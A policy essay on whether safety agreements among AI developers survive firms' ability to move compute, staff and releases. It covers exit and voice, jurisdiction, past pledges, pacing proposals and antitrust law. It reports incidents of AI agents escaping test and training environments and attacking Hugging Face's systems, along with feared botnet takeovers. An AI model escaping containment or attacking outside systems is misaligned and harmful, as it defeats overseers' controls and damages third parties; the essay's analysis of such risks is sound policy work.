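# Can safety agreements among AI developers hold when firms can move compute, staff and releases?

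## Agreements, exit and what ties a firm to a rule

A safety agreement among AI developers is a commitment by companies that build the most capable models to take the same precautions or hold back from the same risky steps. Interest in such agreements rose sharply in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined the call on the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight.

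Safety agreements among AI developers face a difficulty that rules about mines or railways do not, because much of what a developer works with can be moved. A company can put its chips in data centres abroad, its researchers can move to another country, and it can release a product in one market but not another. How far such moves defeat an agreement depends on what the firm can move and on which fact about the firm the agreement relies on.

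### What a developer needs and what it can promise

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, depend above all on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. During training, many chips process data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, and the weights are a computer file that can be copied over a network. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights) and cannot recall them afterwards.

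The firm also needs researchers who know how to set up a training run and what to do when it goes wrong. Eventually it needs customers, whose payments help pay for compute. But a model can be valuable before any customer sees it, because developers can use it for their own work, such as writing software, without releasing it. A rule that applies only from release does not cover this internal use.

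Developers promise each other a wide range of precautions. One is testing before release, in which the developer or an outsider checks a model for dangerous abilities. In June 2026 the US president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to scrutinise frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Another precaution is an independent audit of whether the developer follows its own procedures. Amodei's proposal includes an intrusive version, the embedded evaluator, who is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the developer's systems. Incident reporting requires a firm to tell an authority or its peers when something has gone wrong. A limit on training goes furthest, because it restricts how large a model the firm may build or how quickly it may build the next one.

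These practices apply at different stages of a firm's work. A pre-release test applies when the firm sells a model, so it doesn't cover models the firm keeps for itself. A limit on training applies in the data centre, possibly months before there is a product. Audits and incident reports depend on people with access noticing problems and reporting them. Moving chips abroad may therefore undo a limit on training without affecting a test that customers' governments require.

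### Who can punish a breach

The loosest form of commitment is a unilateral pledge, in which a developer publishes rules for itself and can change them at any time. If it breaks them, customers can go elsewhere and staff can protest or resign. A regulator may step in if the firm has misled consumers, but nobody can enforce the pledge itself.

In a joint pledge, several developers promise the same thing, which gives each of them a reason to watch the others. If one breaks the pledge, the most obvious sanction is for the others to stop complying too. When the promise was to go slowly, that sanction undoes the slowdown it is supposed to protect. The firms could instead write financial penalties into a contract, but Holland & Knight warn that an agreement among rivals to slow down can look like a restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute.

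State-backed agreements, in which a government brokers, monitors or can enforce the terms, vary widely in how strictly they bind firms. The White House Accord of September 2026 is among the loosest. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as "not legally enforceable". A government that wants a stronger agreement can make adherence to a code a condition of public contracts, or accept adherence as evidence that a firm has met its legal duties. A firm expelled from the code would then lose its eligibility for those contracts or its evidence of compliance.

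Only a statute binds a developer that never agreed to it. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they see in internal use, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislature dropped a requirement in an earlier version of the bill for a yearly outside audit starting in 2030.

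SB 53 also shows that the forms can combine. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, a large developer can be punished for failing to comply with its own framework, so a public body can enforce a promise the firm wrote for itself. One weakness is that the firm can write a vague framework, which is harder to breach than a precise one.

### Exit and voice

The standard terms for how members respond to an arrangement they dislike come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman, who distinguished two active responses. People can complain and stay, hoping to improve matters, which he called voice, or take their business elsewhere, which he called exit. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* introduced the pair but dealt only briefly with the state. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) examines what happens when people or their property can leave a state. For an AI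 developer, voice means arguing over an agreement's terms from within, and exit means withdrawing from the agreement or moving the activity it covers beyond its reach.

Hirschman looked at small bands in the forests of Central Brazil and Central Africa whose members commonly dealt with a quarrel by leaving. He concluded that voice is likely to stay weak when people can avoid a dispute so easily. If the same holds for firms, a developer that can leave easily has less reason to bargain patiently over the terms of an agreement.

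How easily an asset can move matters as much as whether its owner wants to move it. Hirschman described how eighteenth-century European writers noticed that a growing share of wealth no longer consisted of land and buildings. Adam Smith thought such wealth was harder to tax than land, because a ruler could hardly ever tell how much of it a man had and because it could go to another country if the tax became too burdensome. Visibility and mobility matter for AI too. A large data centre resembles land because it is hard to hide and impossible to ship in one piece. A file of model weights resembles the bill of exchange, a paper claim to money that Montesquieu admired because merchants could send it anywhere without a trace. Chips and researchers fall somewhere in between.

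Montesquieu welcomed this mobility because it forced rulers to govern more sensibly. His point still has some force, since a developer that leaves because a rule is arbitrary or useless gives the rule's makers valuable information. But Hirschman observed that in his own time, capital often left when a country tried to tax the rich or spread the gains from growth more evenly, so exit obstructed reform. Developers may likewise leave to escape either bad safety rules or worthwhile ones, and they will presumably say the rules were bad in both cases.

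Hirschman also expected exit to give owners of capital less leverage in the largest and most powerful countries, where they feel that they have nowhere else to go. They turn instead to voice, trying to influence public opinion and policy, and become more likely to make concessions. He admitted that his model was simple and fitted an important group of small countries badly. Some of what American developers do is consistent with it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, went to Washington in September 2026 to meet lawmakers and spoke in favour of several proposals for federal rules. One lobbying visit does not show whether OpenAI could leave if it lost the argument.

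Institutions also shape the use of voice. Hall and Soskice, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, place countries on a spectrum between liberal market economies such as the United States, where firms coordinate mainly through markets and contracts, and coordinated market economies such as Germany, where firms rely more on associations, unions and long-term ties. German manufacturers thus have long experience of settling common practices by bargaining with each other, with or without the state.

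### Four meanings of leaving

People use "leaving" an agreement to describe quite different acts by a firm. Suppose a developer in California has promised not to train a model above a certain size until an outside evaluator approves its safeguards.

A firm can break its promise without moving. It can train a larger model than the agreement allows in the same building, either secretly or after announcing that it no longer feels bound. Any penalties in the agreement can still reach the firm because it has not left the country. The difficulty is detecting the breach and having a penalty large enough to matter.

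A firm can keep its offices and existing work in California and put its next training run in another country. Economists use the term leakage for restrained activity that reappears at firms or places an agreement does not cover. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers might move their work to places with fewer restrictions, and compares this to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. The essay describes an incentive but names no developer that has acted on it, so it does not show how common such moves are.

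A firm can move the whole company, including its legal seat, management and most of its staff. This is what people usually think of as "relocation", and it is the hardest kind of move because the firm has to take its people and contracts with it.

A firm can also threaten to move. Such a threat is easy to make, and Hirschman thought that the threat of capital flight could prevent a reform or at least make it more costly and difficult. Its force depends on the firm's outside option, meaning what it can earn if it leaves the agreement, and on whether the government believes the firm would leave. When a threat works, the firm stays and relocation statistics don't record it, so a low number of departures is poor evidence that mobility has had no influence on the rules.

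A government that fears losing its AI industry can try to make staying more attractive, or try to stop firms from moving compute, staff or releases abroad. Hirschman contrasted Ireland, which adopted a national economic plan in 1958 to develop the country and stem emigration, with East Germany, which built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A government can also write the rule so that moving doesn't free a firm from it.

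### Connecting factors

A rule applies to a firm because of a fact about it, such as where its chips are located, where it is incorporated or where it sells. Lawyers call that fact a connecting factor.

If a country forbids training runs above a certain size in data centres on its soil, a developer can rent chips across the border and train there without breaking the rule. If the country instead forbids anyone to sell its residents a model trained in a run above that size unless an outside evaluator has examined it, the developer can train anywhere but still needs the evaluation to sell to those residents.

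The EU AI Act's *Article 2* works largely in this second way. It covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are established. It also covers providers of AI systems outside the Union when people in the Union use the output, so a firm cannot always avoid the Act by closing its European office and serving European users from abroad.

A sales rule can even cover how a firm made the model. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with European copyright law. According to *Recital 106*, as published by the European Commission, this duty applies wherever the copyright-relevant acts behind the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the Union by working to lower standards elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital explicitly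 extends the copyright policy duty abroad but does not mention the neighbouring duty to publish a summary of the training data. A recital also only explains a European law and does not bind anyone by itself. Still, a legislature could use the same approach to attach other conditions about training to the right to sell.

An exit frees a firm from a rule only if it removes the firm from the connecting factor that the rule uses. The table shows whether each of three simple moves does this for each of three connecting factors.

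| Move | Rule based on where chips stand | Rule based on place of incorporation | Rule based on sales in a market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the next model abroad | Yes, for that model | No, unless a separate foreign company does the training and the rule does not cover it | No |
| Reincorporate abroad, keeping chips and customers | No | Yes | No |
| Withdraw the product from the market | No | No | Yes, for that product |

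Breaking the agreement while staying put does not appear, since it changes none of these facts.

Rules based on sales look the hardest to escape, but they are weaker in small markets. A developer may decide to do without customers in a small country, but it will be much more reluctant to give up those in the European Union or the United States. Such rules also tend to take effect late. The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could therefore train a model, keep it for internal use outside the Union, and have no obligations under the Act for that model. This would matter little for most products, which harm few people while they stay in the factory, but a frontier model can help its developer build the next one without ever being sold. Amodei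 argued for pacing partly on the grounds that this use of AI has already begun to shorten the time between generations of models. California's law does cover models at this stage, but it requires only a summary of the risk and does not limit training.

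## The agreements AI developers have made so far

Developers have not yet needed to move anything abroad to escape a joint safety agreement. Most of the agreements they have joined since 2023 have no penalty for breaking them, so a company that dislikes the terms can ignore them, interpret them loosely or decline to sign. The table gives the terms of the five main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who joined | Main promise | Who monitors | Penalty in the agreement | How a member leaves |
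|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies in July, eight in September, Apple in 2024 | Testing before release, protection of unreleased weights, public reporting | Nobody in particular | None | No procedure; the company stops complying |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia | A published safety framework with limits on acceptable risk | Each company, by reporting on itself | None | No procedure; the company stops complying |
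| Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded in 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | Joint safety research and exchange of information on threats | The members | None made public | It gives up membership |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Most large Western developers; xAI in part; Meta refused | Set practices on transparency, copyright and safety | The European Commission's AI Office | None in the code, but fines for breaking the AI Act | It withdraws and proves compliance with the Act another way |
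| White House Accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, with checks by an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's own auditor and board | None | No penalty for walking away |

### The first pledges

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration, among other things, to let outsiders help test models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft and to publish what their models could and could not do. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five other companies made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Until then, no agency had the job of checking that the companies kept them.

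Sixteen companies went further in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the South Korean and British governments hosted. They included the large American developers as well as Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

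As written, this is the strictest limit on training that developers have accepted together. A company could not have escaped it by moving from California to France, because the promise applied to the company wherever it operated. But companies had little need to escape it, since each one chose its own threshold and judged whether its models had crossed it.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, because Google had made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google denied any breach. Nobody had the power to settle the question, so the only consequence for Google was some bad publicity.

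Members of the Frontier Model Forum pay for safety research and write up common practices. Under an agreement announced in 2025, they also tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. A member that leaves stops receiving that information, which gives it a modest reason to stay, but the Forum does not limit what its members train.

### How far companies kept their promises

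In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories' public disclosures against the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose. A firm that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed, so a low score is weak evidence that a company broke its commitments. But the low scores mean that outsiders could not confirm most of what the companies had promised on security.

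In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies that followed the Seoul summit against 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

Many of those criteria go beyond anything the companies had promised, so a score of 35 percent does not mean that a company broke 65 percent of its commitments. However, Stelling and colleagues found one gap that bears directly on the Seoul commitments, as companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without such a threshold, it is very hard to say when a company should have stopped. Both studies predate the commitments companies made in 2026.

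### The European code

The EU Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it gives providers a recognised way to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act, which apply to every provider of general-purpose models in the Union. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies and others. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to assess severe risks, report to the AI Office on their models and notify it of serious incidents.

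Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It criticised the rest of the code as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

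Despite its refusal, Meta must still meet the Act's obligations for models it offers in the Union, and the Commission has warned that providers outside the code may face more requests for information. A company that quits the code therefore avoids some commitments but must do more to show that it complies with the Act, whereas a company that abandoned the Seoul commitments would face no formal consequence.

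### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules first published in 2023, used to contain one of the clearest promises to stop. It committed the company to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that unconditional commitment. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

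Because the new rule requires a developer to pause only if it has a significant lead, two developers a month apart could both adopt it and neither would have to stop, even if both knew their safeguards were inadequate. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Amodei himself thinks that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so the obligation to pause may seldom apply.

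There is a reasonable case for the condition, though. If Anthropic stopped while a less careful rival carried on, the rival might end up with the most capable model, and Anthropic would have less influence over how the industry behaved. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure is also of little use. But Anthropic could make the change without anyone's consent, and other developers that had relied on its earlier promise had no way to enforce it.

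California's SB 53 lets the state punish a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but this may not close the gap. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy. A company that keeps one document for the regulator and another to guide its own decisions can put its more ambitious promises in the one the state does not enforce.

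### Pauses without an agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless both slowed down in 2026 without an agreement requiring it. OpenAI first paused after an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped its isolated test environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and slowed other development, according to Holland & Knight. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the training pause lasted two weeks and covered work meant for deployment.

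OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped a training environment. This time it stopped training and testing its most capable models, a pause it later said came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. Because OpenAI would judge this itself, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had restarted too soon.

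Anthropic paused later, for a different reason. In November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Freedom Bunker reported that the company also held back new frontier releases until it became better at detecting misuse, and introduced a 14-day wait before a model that advances the frontier can help develop later ones, except in safety work.

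This is fairly good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes accept a delay without being legally required to. Anthropic did so nine months after it removed its unconditional promise to pause, so a company's written policy is an imperfect guide to what it will do. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of restraint, because its agents had just attacked someone else's systems and it had repairs to make anyway.

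Employees may have pushed both companies in this direction. In July more than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's cofounders, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by late November many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. This is voice in Hirschman's sense, and it comes from people the companies would find hard to replace.

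While other companies paused, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google may have trained some of them earlier, so the releases do not prove that it gained from the pauses. Still, a six-week pause would use up half of a three-month lead, so a company with such a lead has an obvious interest in making its competitors wait too.

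Investors did not seem alarmed when Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed on the Nasdaq for less than two weeks, were trading more than 8 percent higher that day, according to The National. But AI companies' shares had been fluctuating generally, so one day's trading is weak evidence of the longer-term cost.

### Amodei's three steps

The current proposals for pacing began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 12 September. Amodei pointed to the growing use of AI to build its successors and to the Hugging Face incident, which had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The forecast rests on his own judgement of how fast capabilities will grow.

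Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order.

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its systems. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the process that produces them.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help where competition law stands in the way.
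3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Musk's endorsement did not commit xAI to any specific action.

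Evaluators under this proposal would have access to a developer's offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could publish their findings, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. In practice the access appears to have been narrower. Thezvi credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but argues that they have not granted the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei wrote in November only that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Complete access would let others check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, though it would not itself slow the company down.

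The actual limits come in the second step. They could include a checkpoint. When a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to demonstrate specified safety properties before continuing. Holland & Knight note that Amodei also suggested limits on the inputs to AI progress, including the amount of training compute and the use of AI to improve AI.

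Checkpoints let a developer proceed as soon as it has the required evidence, but they require agreement on how to measure danger and safety. A company might also avoid a checkpoint by not looking hard for the capability that triggers it. A limit on compute is cruder but easier to state. It would also tempt companies to get more capability out of the same compute.

Amodei argued that by acting together, developers would gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. This addresses the problem that led to Anthropic's February rewrite, since a company loses less by waiting if its rivals also wait. The second step would also cover developers in several democratic countries, so a company could not escape it by moving from the United States to another participating country. It could still escape by moving to a country outside the arrangement, which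 is one reason for the third step.

### The White House Accord

The six developers and chip makers that signed the White House Accord on 29 September accepted much less than this. Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed alongside Amodei and Musk. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese or European developer.

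The signatories promised four layers of control. First, they would monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Second, an internal team would check that these controls worked. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board would receive reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

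Some of this is useful. A board committee that receives an auditor's report cannot plausibly deny knowing about the problems in it. The promise to monitor models during training also covers internal use.

But the company chooses its own auditor, and the signatories did not create a common government-appointed auditor or agree on one testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. They did agree to meet regularly to develop standards. An outside auditor assessing a company's controls also need not have the continuing access of an embedded evaluator, although Amodei later described the Accord as advocating similar steps. The companies did not agree to slow anything down.

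The newsletter AI Central described the Accord as 308 words long, with no deadlines and no consequences for companies that failed to comply. It also argued that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If that is right, the companies mostly agreed to continue what they were doing. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball treats it as a continuation of self-regulation.

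The companies agreed to some deadlines on 3 December, when their representatives met members of the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) reported. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim to" have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

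Deadlines make some failures easy to see. By January, anyone can ask whether a signatory has hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain why. It is much harder to tell whether the auditor has enough access or the minimum standards are adequate. There is still no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, so the companies at least answer to a senior official.

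The Accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and this may eventually matter more than the deadlines. AI Central saw an advantage for them, because a law based on the Accord would require an organisation that the large companies already have and smaller competitors would need to build. Such a law would also remove the option of abandoning the commitments, which a company intent on avoiding obligations would presumably want to keep.

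### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he moved from voluntary steps to legislation. He wrote that a law should contain five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing of the frontier generally.

*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes a proposed law that would require developers to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testing would follow, and the government could block a model it considered unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. The law would therefore cover internal use as well as released models.

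The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to give people time to study each model before it influences its successor. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what he wants Congress to impose on everyone. The gap gives a rough sense of how much further Anthropic would go if it knew its rivals had to do the same, though the company may have chosen 14 days as a first step.

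VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He did not want a federal law to override stricter state laws in most areas, and he thought companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even if they had followed the rules.

Amodei had not given up on voluntary action, and argued that careful companies can put pressure on others through what he called a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then often take more interest in the practice. Losing recruits is a sanction of a kind because researchers are scarce, but it works only for practices that recruits can see and care about. Competitors would also find it harder to copy a long delay in training than a new evaluation team.

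Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

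OpenAI suggests measuring models by their perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the words that come next. OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and promised to publish its progress over time. Companies could compare scores only if they used the same test text and method, and a good score does not show what a model can do with tools or over a long task. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the decision to depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

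OpenAI wanted shared standards mainly because it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind. But Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without those details, companies could accept the proposal in public and interpret it very differently. Amodei's proposal is closer to something a legislature could debate.

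Other executives expressed support but were no more specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to ensure that humans always control AI, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said regulation was necessary. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan an attempt to impose fixed costs that large companies could absorb and start-ups could not. He was particularly worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. A law could exempt those models and apply only to frontier models, but safety advocates say small models can also be dangerous, especially when users can download and modify them. Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei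 had said nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

Others thought the plan was too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build such systems first. Thezvi supports many of his proposals but doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them, since someone has to decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough.

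A law passed by Congress would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. To address this, Amodei proposed combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese access to data centres over the internet, and stronger protection for model weights, according to The National. His plan for slowing development at home therefore depends on whether governments can control where compute goes and who can use it.

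## What competition and consumer law allow

Until Congress passes a pacing law, developers that want to slow down together have to rely on an agreement among themselves, which is risky under US competition law. Courts will generally refuse to enforce an illegal agreement against a company that leaves it, and the companies that kept to it could even have to pay damages to their own customers.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

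Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The section also applies only when separate companies act together, so the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic do not violate it if each company decided independently.

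Courts condemn some agreements as illegal per se, without examining their effects. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, market allocation and output restrictions among these. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits and considering the restraint's nature and history, and the companies' reasons for it.

An agreement among AI developers to improve their models more slowly resembles an output restriction, such as an agreement among oil producers to pump less, which leaves customers with less oil at a higher price. With slower improvement, subscribers pay for a worse model than competition would have given them, and the developers may save a great deal on compute.

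The resemblance isn't perfect, because a developer could sell as much of its current model as it liked while holding back the next one. Courts also tend to reserve per se treatment for kinds of agreement they know well, and they have seen far more price fixing than agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, but the case settled. A court might therefore apply the rule of reason to a pacing agreement, though no developer could count on it.

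### Safety as a defence

The Supreme Court has already rejected an argument very similar to one that AI developers might make under the rule of reason, that slowing down prevents disasters. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics prohibited members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and so endanger the public.

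The Court held, without deciding whether this was true, that the rule of reason concerns a restraint's effect on competition, so defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It added that many products can be dangerous, and that exempting them all would amount to repealing the Act. Only Congress could decide that an industry was too dangerous for competition.

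Amodei argues for pacing partly on the grounds that competition makes developers move too fast, which is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument in the 1978 case. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the ruling arguably bars agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the experts it consulted disagreed among themselves on several points, and this reading of the case is common.

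Developers have a better argument when a safety measure improves competition. For example, a bank buying an AI model cannot easily tell whether the model will leak the bank's files, and a common test would help it compare products. But a rogue model could also harm many people who are not customers of any developer. Preventing a botnet from taking over the internet is an excellent reason for developers to slow down, but it is hard to describe as a benefit to competition among chatbots.

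### Three possible agreements

It is probably lawful for developers to share their methods for testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The closest precedent is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

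The companies would still have to be careful about what else they revealed. A test method is technical information, but rivals can learn from an unreleased model's results how good it is and perhaps when it will be ready. The companies could reduce that risk by sending results to an independent evaluator. They should also let smaller developers use the methods, since a test available only to the largest companies could exclude competitors.

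A common checkpoint before release is harder to judge. If the companies publish an objective safety standard and each decides how and when to meet it, the arrangement looks much like an ordinary product standard. If they agree that none may release a model until all are satisfied, each company gives its rivals a veto over its releases. According to Mondaq, coordinating on release timing and deployment conditions is legally riskier than exchanging threat information. The 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate on them.

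Of the three agreements, a cap on training compute would carry the most legal risk. Each developer would promise to use less of an input that makes its product better, even if it had solved its safety problems. The companies would have to persuade a court not to treat the cap as an output restriction. They would then have to defend it without arguing that competition itself is unsafe, which the Supreme Court rejected as a defense in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, and they would probably fail.

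The agreements that would slow development most are also the hardest to defend. A cap on compute would delay a model, but firms can share test methods without delaying anything.

### Punishing a company that leaves

Suppose several developers adopt a checkpoint and one releases a model without passing it. The others could sue for a penalty written into their contract, but if the checkpoint is illegal, the lawsuit would fail and would also draw the attention of regulators and customers to the agreement.

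They could instead jointly refuse to supply the defector with compute, which might hurt it badly because several large developers also rent compute out. But a group boycott can break section 1. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the designers could not combine to police copying themselves, even if it was unlawful. AI developers would face the same objection if they tried to police each other's safety.

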